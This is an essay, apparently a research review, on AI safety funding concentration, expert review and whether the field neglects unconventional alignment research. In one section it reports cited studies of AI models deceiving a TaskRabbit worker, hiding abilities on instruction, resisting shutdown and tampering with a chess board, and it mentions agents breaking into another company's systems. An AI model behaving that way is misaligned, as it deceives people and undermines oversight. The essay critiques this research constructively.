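| LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum | Readers and existing members | Arguments they find valuable | Anyone can post on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum is selective |

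A researcher turned down by one evaluator can often try another. How much this helps depends on how much money each evaluator controls and whether they decide independently.

### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest charitable funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

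Coefficient has too few grantmakers to give this money away. Its staff explain in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they closed an open call for proposals to make time for strategy and headhunting, which take far more work per dollar. They now identify gaps in the field and then look for people to fill them. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* invites anyone who wants to work on one of those gaps to send a brief expression of interest. Coefficient's separate *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was open to applicants worldwide until January 2026.

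Headhunting works well if grantmakers know what the field lacks, but it does little for ideas they have not thought of. They would have no reason to look for a statistician who counts fish, for example. That would be neglect rather than suppression, but headhunting would have helped cause it.

Some smaller funders are easier to approach for people they don't know. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, lists one that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, although it is in transition and may pay late. Another began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. Grants of this size could pay a mathematician for a year but would not buy much computing power.

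Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Many of its main grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source, so each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one dollar more. This gives the other donor more influence over organisations that Coefficient already wants to support, but it does not help those that Coefficient has turned down.

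Coefficient's staff also advise dozens of other AI safety funders. This matters for premise 4, the claim that people whom experts turn down have no adequate second route. Suppose ten funders each have a 10% chance of backing an unusual proposal. If they decide independently, the applicant has a 65% chance of at least one grant. If seven of them follow the same adviser, only four decisions are independent, and the chance falls to 34%.

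### What the funding figures leave out

A hand-built dataset of AI safety funding, posted on LessWrong in 2026, lists 79 grants since 2005 worth about $764 million. No single funder dominates in these figures. Open Philanthropy gave about $177 million, or 23%, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses expert panels, gave $144 million.

However, the 23% counts only grants that the dataset's author could list individually. Open Philanthropy's annual totals, which include listed grants, come to about $305 million. Using these totals in place of the listed grants, to avoid counting the same dollars twice, raises the funder's share to $305 million out of about $890 million, or roughly a third. Money can also be counted twice when one funder contributes to another's programme, as OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences did with the British government's Alignment Project.

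Even a third is probably too low an estimate of Coefficient's share in recent years. The dataset records about $335 million from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, but Coefficient reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025 alone. If all other funders together gave no more than $335 million, Coefficient's share was at least 60%. But the dataset may also be missing other funders' grants, and Coefficient may pay out its commitments over several years.

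Governments gave very little before 2023 but account for about 44% of the dataset's total. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest government source, at about $159 million, followed by the British research agency ARIA at $74 million. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union contributed smaller sums. Several of these figures are announced budgets, while most of the philanthropic ones are grants made, so the 44% figure probably overstates the governments' share.

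Governments also have preferences. Most of the Canadian, Australian and European money in the dataset went to evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. Someone with a new way of testing models could therefore approach several governments, while a mathematician working on agent foundations would have fewer options. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research in general.

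The dataset's biggest gap is what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Its only corporate grants come from an industry fund that gave $9.2 million. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Leaving out such spending can make a research direction look underfunded. The dataset has only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and its author calculates that scientific attention to the subject, measured by papers, is 37 times greater than its funding. Much of the missing money may have gone into company salaries. The dataset also lists a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, separately from the grants.

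One person chose the dataset's categories and collected data more thoroughly for recent years than for earlier ones. The dataset is useful for seeing which kinds of funder have entered the field, but not for calculating exact shares.

### New money from Anthropic and OpenAI

Two newer sources of funding could provide far more than all these sums. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares to charity and the company would add about $53 billion. One per cent of the total would be $760 million, about as much as all the grants in the dataset. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares, but they can change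 their minds.

Anthropic has put another 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund may pay for little safety research, since the company's examples of possible uses are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people.

Many new donors could give the field more variety. If a thousand Anthropic employees each chose what to fund, they would resemble Kuhn's scientists, who weigh the same evidence differently and so back different approaches. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns of groupthink, because many of the employees share a worldview with the staff of the nonprofits they are likely to support. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that many of his colleagues are "socially integrated into the AI safety community". Some may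 let Coefficient decide where their money goes.

Donors with shares in AI companies also create a conflict of interest for anyone who checks those companies' work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But a nonprofit funded by a foundation may still depend on AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes how OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices.

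The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit side of OpenAI, has a broader programme. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads it, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Model safety is one of four areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. The foundation intends the model-safety money for independent testing, industry standards and basic research. The basic research could include unconventional work, but Zaremba is also a co-founder of OpenAI.

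### Getting a job, a place or a reader

Inside an AI company, a project may need approval from people who are not experts in the subject. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers closely before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than merit. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are recollections. If they are right, some work goes unpublished for commercial reasons. This is a different problem from the one in premise 2, that experts rate unconventional proposals below their merit.

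Outsiders may also need a company's permission to study its models closely. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. A researcher working alone would probably have to persuade one of these four organisations to try an unfamiliar method.

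Many newcomers start in a training programme. The best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. With so few places, MATS has to reject many able people even if its selectors are open-minded. It could also narrow the field if mentors mostly choose applicants who want to continue the mentors' work, much as laboratories in O'Connor's model start new laboratories like themselves.

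Applicants also benefit from knowing the person who chooses. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a small research team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. This saves time, and the person he knows may well be good, but it disadvantages people from other fields, whom he is least likely to have met.

Conferences are formally more open, but many safety researchers avoid them. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. David Krueger, an AI professor, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. So even if a conference accepts an outsider's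 paper, the people who decide on grants may not have read it.

People usually earn membership of the Alignment Forum by first posting good work on LessWrong, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. This gives an unknown amateur a chance that a university might not, but a professor with a long record elsewhere has to build a reputation again with a new audience.

### Agreeing about the risk is not agreeing about the research

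Only agreement about research bears on premise 1, but much of the evidence concerns agreement about the risk from AI. Grantmakers can agree on one without agreeing on the other. Five grantmakers might all think that AI could cause a catastrophe but each favour a different research direction, so an unusual proposal could appeal to any of five different tastes. Another five might disagree about how likely a catastrophe is but all insist on experiments with existing models, so they would all reject a purely mathematical proposal.

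Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups had merged into one community. Its members share an interest in risks to humanity's survival and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The paper is evidence that many people in the field share assumptions, which the field's forums, career advice and prizes help to spread, but it does not measure how much they agree about which research will help.

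*Big Picture AI Safety* comes closer to answering that question. It reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, including the one in which Garriga-Alonso doubted several theoretical programmes. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI with the wrong goals would take over, and two explicitly disagreed. The interviewees were most enthusiastic about interpretability, tests that treat a model as a black box, and governance research. They did not agree on what mistakes the field had made, but common answers included excessive insularity and too little independent thought.

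The choice of interviewees affects both results. Everyone the interviewer approached already took the risk of existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so their agreement on that point means little. The interviewer also looked for people with different opinions, which would make the field seem more divided than it is. But nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so one well-known dissenting view was missing.

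The more recent survey by Bo and colleagues also covers AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on harms such as discrimination. Respondents agreed that research on human subjects is valuable but differed on which methods produce valid evidence. One participant complained that people have an "obsession with a single metric". Reviewers have to judge a proposal's method, so agreement on a broad topic may not help the applicant much. However, about 71% of respondents worked in universities, and the survey provides little information about the grantmakers and company managers who control most of the money.

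*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations were within either the AI safety or the AI ethics community. Two equally large groups that mixed at random would have about half their collaborations within a group, so some separation is normal. Bo and colleagues also cite Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found that researchers in the two fields sometimes confront or ignore each other and sometimes try to bring the fields together.

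This division gives some rejected researchers a second audience. A study of how people come to depend on chatbots might do badly with technical safety reviewers and well at an ethics conference. A proposal about whether future models will deceive their developers would gain less from being sent to an ethics conference instead.

Testing premise 1 requires having a representative sample of the field rate the same list of directions, which none of this research did. The interviews suggest that a few directions were popular and that researchers were otherwise quite divided. But if one funder supplies most of the philanthropic money, agreement among its staff may matter more than agreement across the field.

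### Is the field too insular?

Transformer argues that the field's social life makes groupthink more likely. Funders and researchers work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities, and many are friends or partners. People also move between companies, nonprofits and funders. METR, for example, has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient. (Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, so at least some criticism of the field comes from inside its own funding network.)

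Critics think this closeness has benefited particular topics. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own work on the subject, so the major companies do not all have the same research priorities.

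Other researchers worry about studies of whether AIs "scheme", meaning that they secretly pursue their own aims. They say a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers, and they compare the risk of wishful interpretation to what happened when scientists tried to teach apes language in the 1970s. They want stricter tests of the claims rather than an end to the research. If they are right, insularity does a different harm from the one in the five premises, because it allows weak conventional work to be accepted.

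*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh on new work, because other teams can seldom replicate a result before publication. The pilot has no comparison sample from the rest of machine learning, so it cannot show that AI safety is unusually bad.

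The field is insular partly because it began as an unconventional idea. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Its supporters found private donors and built their own institutions instead of waiting for computer science departments to accept it. Somebody with an idea that people in AI safety consider fringe would now need to find donors who do not take Coefficient's advice.

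## The charge that AI safety turns away unconventional work, and the replies

Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, made the charge about any science that studies threats to human survival in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2018). AE Studio, a software consultancy with its own alignment research programme, made it about AI alignment specifically and supported it with a survey.

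### Hot and cold searches

Currie took the terms "hot" and "cold" from thermodynamics, where the molecules of a hot substance move in larger, more erratic jumps. In a cold search, researchers work methodically through solutions close to those they already expect, while in a hot search they jump to distant solutions, including some that have failed before. He defines a researcher's creativity as proportional to the likelihood of attempting a distant solution, where distance depends on the researcher's prior beliefs. Asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, a cold searcher tries 9, while a hot searcher might try 11, because the sequence could be 1 followed by the odd primes.

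A community of cautious researchers can search widely if its members start from very different places. A funder could therefore get variety by backing ten cautious people from ten disciplines, without having to identify mavericks. Even a community with adventurous members can search badly if nobody records what has failed.

Currie argues that science rewards cold searches. He builds on Stanford's history of professional science and adds other pressures. One is that the best journals in a discipline prefer its core topics, so interdisciplinary work can hurt a career. Another is what the philosopher Huw Price calls a reputation trap, where scientists lose standing merely for taking a disreputable idea seriously.

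Currie thinks threats to human survival call for hot searches. Many of them have no precedent to learn from. They involve systems that affect one another in ways nobody can isolate. For example, an extreme solar flare would knock out satellites, and the damage would spread through trade, transport and health care. Nobody has a complete list of the threats. He concludes that incentives in this area should favour exploration, though he accepts that cold searches may be best for most of science.

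Currie argues from plausibility. He calls his list of conservative pressures speculative, leaves the choice of remedies to later work, and warns that experiments with incentives would put scientists' livelihoods at risk. His premises also fit research on future systems better than research on today's models, because a system more capable than any person would be unprecedented. Researchers can run today's models thousands of times under controlled conditions, and a methodical search may suit that work well.

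Currie admits that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, raised a related problem using remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli. Rovelli had complained that theoretical physicists were too ready to discard well-tested theories and speculate with little guidance, and he partly blamed their reading of Popper and Kuhn. If he is right, physicists have been searching hot, under much the same incentives as other scientists, and have made little progress. Schneider concluded that nobody yet understands well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science. This does not refute Currie's case for variety, but it means we cannot presume that more variety is better.

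### AE Studio's charge

The company's post *Science advances one funeral at a time* applies Kuhn to alignment. It argues that scientists can easily judge work within a paradigm but find it nearly impossible to compare paradigms, a position close to the one Kuhn softened in 1969. The post says that alignment attracts able people who want to solve the problem but also care about their careers, so many choose safe, established topics. It adds that most of these researchers admitted in a poll that such approaches probably won't solve the core problems in time. It predicts that the most important ideas will come from people whose proposals "initially sounded ridiculous", and ends by inviting readers with such an idea to work on it with AE Studio.

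One commenter replied that most of the exciting claims he had seen experts dismiss were false, such as the claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. He thought the field needed standards that better separated promising ideas from hype, rather than lower standards. AE Studio agreed. Another commenter said that mockery and ostracism did more harm than criticism, because a scientist whose unusual project fails often can't get money to try something else. Both points could be true even if experts don't usually reject good ideas.

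### What the survey found

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports AE Studio's early 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom responded to posts on online forums. Most were under 30, about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. They rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, then guessed how the community as a whole would answer.

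Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks). They also did not think it covered the range of plausible approaches well. They ranked evaluations and interpretability as the most promising directions, followed by work on making existing kinds of model more honest and robust. Plans to have AI solve alignment ranked lower, and theoretical work ranked last. Respondents also predicted this ranking accurately.

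This survey comes closest to directly testing premise 1, that experts share standards about what is worth pursuing, because respondents all rated the same list. But the published ranking doesn't show how much they disagreed. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer report that also covers effective altruists, explains that the company scored each answer from −2 to +2 and added the scores, so opposing answers cancel out. The sample is also limited to people who read alignment forums and chose to take part.

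The results support the post's argument less than it claims. Respondents judged whether alignment research as a whole was on track, and that includes theory and the sort of work AE Studio does. Someone can doubt that the field will succeed in time and still think it is working on the right things. The answer about coverage helps the company's case more, because respondents were complaining directly that the research was too narrow. However, respondents who wanted a wider range of approaches still ranked theory last, and they may have had good reasons to think the existing theoretical work was weak.

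Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quicker, easier to measure and more prestigious. If so, this is the kind of narrowing that occurs when everyone picks the project most likely to impress. Berg and colleagues report no question about why respondents preferred one direction to another, so the data cannot show whether they hold this preference for those reasons or because they think the work is more useful.

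AE Studio now advertises that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers think today's methods will solve the problem before AGI. The others may be unsure rather than convinced that the methods will fail. On another page, AE Studio calls the people it surveyed "top" researchers, although it recruited them through open forum posts. The advertising omits the survey's finding that respondents were more hopeful of significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be.

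In their written comments, some respondents called the community small, insular and too influenced by a few thinkers, and complained that it lacked agreement on research strategy. Both complaints can be true if those few thinkers disagree with one another, as Whitley expected in a field with rival schools. AE Studio used a language model to summarise the comments, so the summary shows what people complained about but not how many made each complaint.

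### Agent foundations

In the mid-2010s, agent foundations was close to the centre of alignment research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on questions such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet had time to prove. By 2025, agent foundations made up less than 1% of the safety papers Silva classified. MIRI itself had made policy and public communication its priorities in 2024, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

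Some unconventional work did get funded. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. The next year it gave $3.75 million, partly because one respected machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of a MIRI paper. A panel that averaged its reviewers' scores might well have turned MIRI down.

Defenders of the field can argue that a good research direction gathers supporters over time, so a small following after ten years is some evidence against the direction. This reasoning works only if newcomers could have afforded to try it. The commenter who defended experts' scepticism gave an example from his own field, mathematics. Many mathematicians, including young ones, hated Jacob Lurie's work on higher category theory, but it spread anyway. He thought it helped that mathematics needs little funding. Agent foundations doesn't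 need large computers either, but its researchers need salaries, which university mathematicians already have.

The low ratings were correct if the theorists failed by standards they would accept themselves, for instance if they couldn't prove the results they had said a theory of agents would need. The ratings were suppression if reviewers marked the work down for lacking experiments, or for its uncertain connection to real systems, while funding experiments whose connection to safety was just as uncertain. To find out, someone would have to compare theoretical and experimental proposals and check whether reviewers demanded the same kind of justification from both. MIRI's change of priorities doesn't show which explanation is right, since its leaders had lost hope in alignment research in general.

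Work in this direction continues. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes a 2026 seminar in which participants tutored one another on the fundamental difficulties of alignment and looked for new ways to frame the problem.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also came out of alignment research, and it succeeded so completely that many people no longer think of it as safety work. People compare two of a model's answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer A is usually

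1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

so a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers then train the first model to produce answers with high scores. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. One keyword count found 25 preprints on this and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025.

This history shows that an idea from alignment can gain acceptance throughout machine learning. It is weak evidence about how experts treat unconventional proposals, because the method met the ordinary standards of the discipline. Anyone could check how often the scores matched people's choices, and companies soon found that the method improved their products. Agent foundations lacks both a comparable test and a demonstrated benefit to products.

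The case also shows how counting papers can mislead. As a method becomes standard practice, authors may stop presenting it as safety research, so its share of safety papers can fall even though nobody has rejected it.

Critics could still argue that the field rates the method too highly. AE Studio says that the method shapes how a model behaves without aligning "the model underneath", and that people find ways around the safeguards of new models within hours of release. If so, commercial value may have attracted researchers to a method that does less for safety than its popularity suggests. Researchers could look for evidence of this by comparing the method with others that looked equally promising for safety but did nothing to improve the product. If experts rated those methods equally well and only the companies ignored them, the market narrowed the field's research, rather than expert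 consensus.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, how a neural network produces its answers. Introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Robert Wiblin said that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The field was clearly not suppressed, but some critics think the enthusiasm for it had little to do with merit.

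Dan Hendrycks blamed Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Other researchers complain that newcomers ignore older research on language models and so reinvent its methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability, joked in a passage quoted by the publication Transformer, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

The outside grants on record for interpretability are small, which fits Hendrycks's complaint about Anthropic better than his complaint about grantmakers. But interpretability work has spread well beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors at Apollo Research, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT as well as Anthropic. Researchers elsewhere may still have chosen their problems because Anthropic made them fashionable.

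Some leaders in interpretability then changed course. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on particular safety problems. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and give a clear result. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out, and inventing new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said he had learned from Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. According to Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead".

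Anthropic has been less pessimistic about the methods, but it has also turned towards practical uses. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, as a valuable tool. Anthropic says it increasingly applies its methods to real models, and it has trained Claude to translate its internal numbers into readable text.

The field adopted an idea quickly, and within about five years some of its best-known supporters had publicly lowered their hopes for it. That is hard to reconcile with the charge that the field protects its consensus. But the reassessment creates a new group of outsiders, the people who still want to reverse-engineer a whole model. If simple methods do as well as theirs on a fair range of tasks, their proposals deserve a low rating. However, proxy tasks favour work that produces early results. A commenter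 on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin explaining in advance how his theory would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Google DeepMind allows curiosity-driven exploration, but advises setting a time limit and then checking the result on a proxy task. Both a method that needs fifteen years to beat the simple ones and a method that never beats them would fail that check.

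### An attempt to produce unusual agendas

In 2022 Conjecture, an alignment company, tried to fix the shortage of new approaches with an incubator called Refine. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which gave Conjecture's reasons for the program, argued that newcomers learn the field from established researchers and absorb their assumptions about what the problem is. This diagnosis resembles Kuhn's account of training. The paper also said that people wrongly believed they had to read all the earlier literature or have a background in machine learning, and that beginners working alone got almost no feedback.

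Refine used money from the Long-Term Future Fund to pay five people for three months and cover their travel and housing. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to think about alignment. For the other ten weeks they developed ideas, discussed them with a generalist mentor and wrote them up. Established researchers agreed to judge at least some of the results.

Adam Shimi, who ran the Refine programme, wanted researchers with radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he counted none among the five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which weren't radically different from existing ones. One was still working on an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help build the field, and one wanted to learn more first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they had published about 25 posts.

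Shimi partly blamed the recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites, where he was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He also came to doubt the goal of producing new researchers with new agendas, because he thought it left the hard question of what would solve alignment to others. Conjecture planned no further cohorts.

The result suggests that unusual agendas are scarce even when someone is paying for them, which points to neglect rather than suppression, but the evidence is weak. If each participant had a 20% chance of producing a radically new agenda in three months, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Refine also didn't remove the influence of expert opinion altogether, since participants knew that established researchers would judge their work and that they would need grants or jobs afterwards. A larger programme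 that recruited from distant disciplines would be more informative. If its participants produced sound new agendas and then couldn't get funding, the critics would have a much better case.

### The field's replies

People who reject the charge can point out that researchers have many more places to apply than they used to. One timeline lists 24 new AI safety organisations in 2024, and governments now fund the work alongside foundations. But many of those organisations specialise in interpretability or evaluations, the directions that AE Studio's respondents already liked best.

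The field also admits people without the usual credentials. Yudkowsky has no university degree, and most of AE Studio's respondents had been in the field for less than two years. In the sciences Stanford described, by contrast, most researchers do not win a large grant of their own until middle age. But people who are admitted to the field are not necessarily free to disagree. Shimi complained that newcomers learn the established view from the mentors who let them in.

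Alignment was once a fringe idea. Saphra told Transformer that academics were as suspicious of it as they would be of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". It grew anyway on private money, which shows that an idea can survive expert rejection. But alignment is one success, and nobody has counted the fringe ideas that looked for a patron in the same years and failed to find one. The example may even support the critics, since the field exists because donors ignored the consensus of computer scientists.

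AE Studio's own situation does not fit its charge well. It has said that it puts the profits of its consulting business into its own technology projects, and Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a map of the field's research agendas, estimates that about 15 people work full time on the programme. AE Studio also lists collaborators from Anthropic and Redwood Research. A company with profitable clients therefore has the second route that premise 4 says is missing, although a mathematician without a business to live on does not.

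### Too little doubt about favoured ideas

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) worry that a close-knit community is too easy on the ideas it likes. They compare research on scheming AIs with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, so their criticism comes from within the field.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and famously signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers who had raised such animals almost as their own children collected moments like this, but didn't work out how often fitting combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. When he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim,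 and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funders then stopped supporting the research.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in the work on scheming. They object that people repeat a few striking anecdotes much more often than the details behind them. For example, people often say that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but rarely add that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model.

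Their other main complaint is about missing comparisons. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. In another, a model told to pursue a goal at all costs sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, the resistance to shutdown may be confusion between instructions.

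They do not say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they acknowledge that some studies already use control conditions and that the field is good at releasing its data and code. Some of their examples also survive the criticism. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program, which is hard to dismiss as an accident. The comparison with apes shows how sincere researchers can go wrong when they share a hope or, in the case of AI, a fear, but it cannot show that the claims about AI are false.

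Critics who complain of suppression usually want more lenient reviewers, while Summerfield and colleagues want stricter ones, but the two complaints are compatible. Suppose a reviewer gives a study of scheming 7 out of 10 when it deserves 5, and gives the statistician's proposal to estimate hidden flaws the 6 it deserves. If there is money for only one, the statistician loses despite a fair score. Requiring a proper control condition in the popular study would correct this without lowering the standard for the unusual one.

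## Which parts of the claim can be tested in a field this small

The public record does not show whether reviewers treated agent foundations fairly, but funders could find out how reviewers treat the next unusual proposal. AI safety now has enough researchers and applications to test the first four premises at least roughly. Premise 5, that the field explores less than it should to meet its aims, is much harder to test because researchers don't agree on how to recognise success.

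### Measuring agreement and the novelty penalty

Premise 1, that experts share standards, is the easiest to test. Researchers could list everyone who works for an AI safety organisation or has recently published on the subject, draw names at random and ask each person to rate the same twenty research directions. In a field of about 1,100 people, 300 replies would put each percentage within about 5 points of the true figure, provided that those who reply hold similar views to those who don't. The researchers should publish the spread of answers as well as the totals.

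A survey of the field should ask respondents both to rate research directions and to predict which ones funders will support. If their ratings differ widely but their predictions agree, the apparent consensus is about what funders like. Grantmakers need a separate survey, but there are so few of them that the survey team would have to ask nearly all of them and would struggle to keep their answers anonymous.

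A funder could test premise 2, that experts rate unconventional proposals below their merit, by copying the medical-school experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 evaluators. AI safety has enough proposals for this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project. Evaluators are scarcer, since 142 people would be about an eighth of the field.

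Researchers in AI safety could improve on the medical experiment by writing each proposal twice, so that only its apparent novelty differs. In one version, the statistician presents the estimate of hidden flaws as a method from ecology and cites papers on fish. In the other, the statistician presents the same formula and pilot results as an extension of a familiar benchmark. Each evaluator reads one version, chosen at random, so any systematic difference in scores must come from the wording.

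In the medical experiment, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points after Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for differences in evaluators' harshness and proposals' strength. With the same spread, a study would need about 180 scores for each version to detect a half-point penalty reliably. Thirty-six evaluators reading ten proposals each could provide enough scores for both versions. But this design only detects a dislike of unfamiliar presentation, because rewording a proposal can't make an unusual central idea conventional.

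### Do scores decide, and does rejection end a project?

Some figures relevant to premise 3, that experts' ratings decide who gets money, come from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, described an open call that drew over 1,700 applications, of which the fund supported 69. The percentages they gave for first reviewers' scores imply roughly the following:

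| First reviewer's score out of 10 | Applications | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 340 | 61 | 18% |
| At least 4 but below 6 | 390 | 5 | 1% |
| Below 4 | 970 | 3 | 0.3% |

The lower two rows could be off by a few grants because of rounding. Even so, applications with one low initial score almost always failed, and most with a high score failed too. The table doesn't show that the fund lost good ideas, because most applications had little to do with its goals. Only 15 of the 69 grants were for AI.

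The Alignment Project also rejected most applications at the first stage. It received at least 800, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 of those. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance for applicants allowed one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. A study that examined only the full proposals would miss most of the rejections.

Researchers could test premise 4, that rejected applicants have no adequate second route, by contacting the applicants two years after rejection. Boudreau and colleagues note that applicants in other sciences abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects. Critics would need to show that rejected unconventional projects in AI safety end more often than equally good conventional ones, and that they end for lack of money, since an applicant may also drop a project because the reviewers were right.

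In a comment on the Future Fund's update, Parker Whitfill suggested using regression discontinuity, which compares projects just above and just below the funding line. If a score of 6.0 wins a grant and 5.9 does not, the projects on either side should be nearly equal in quality, so a large difference in their outcomes is probably due to the money. This works only if the funder follows the scores closely, and it can't show how funding would affect proposals that reviewers placed far below the line.

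### How many proposals a study needs

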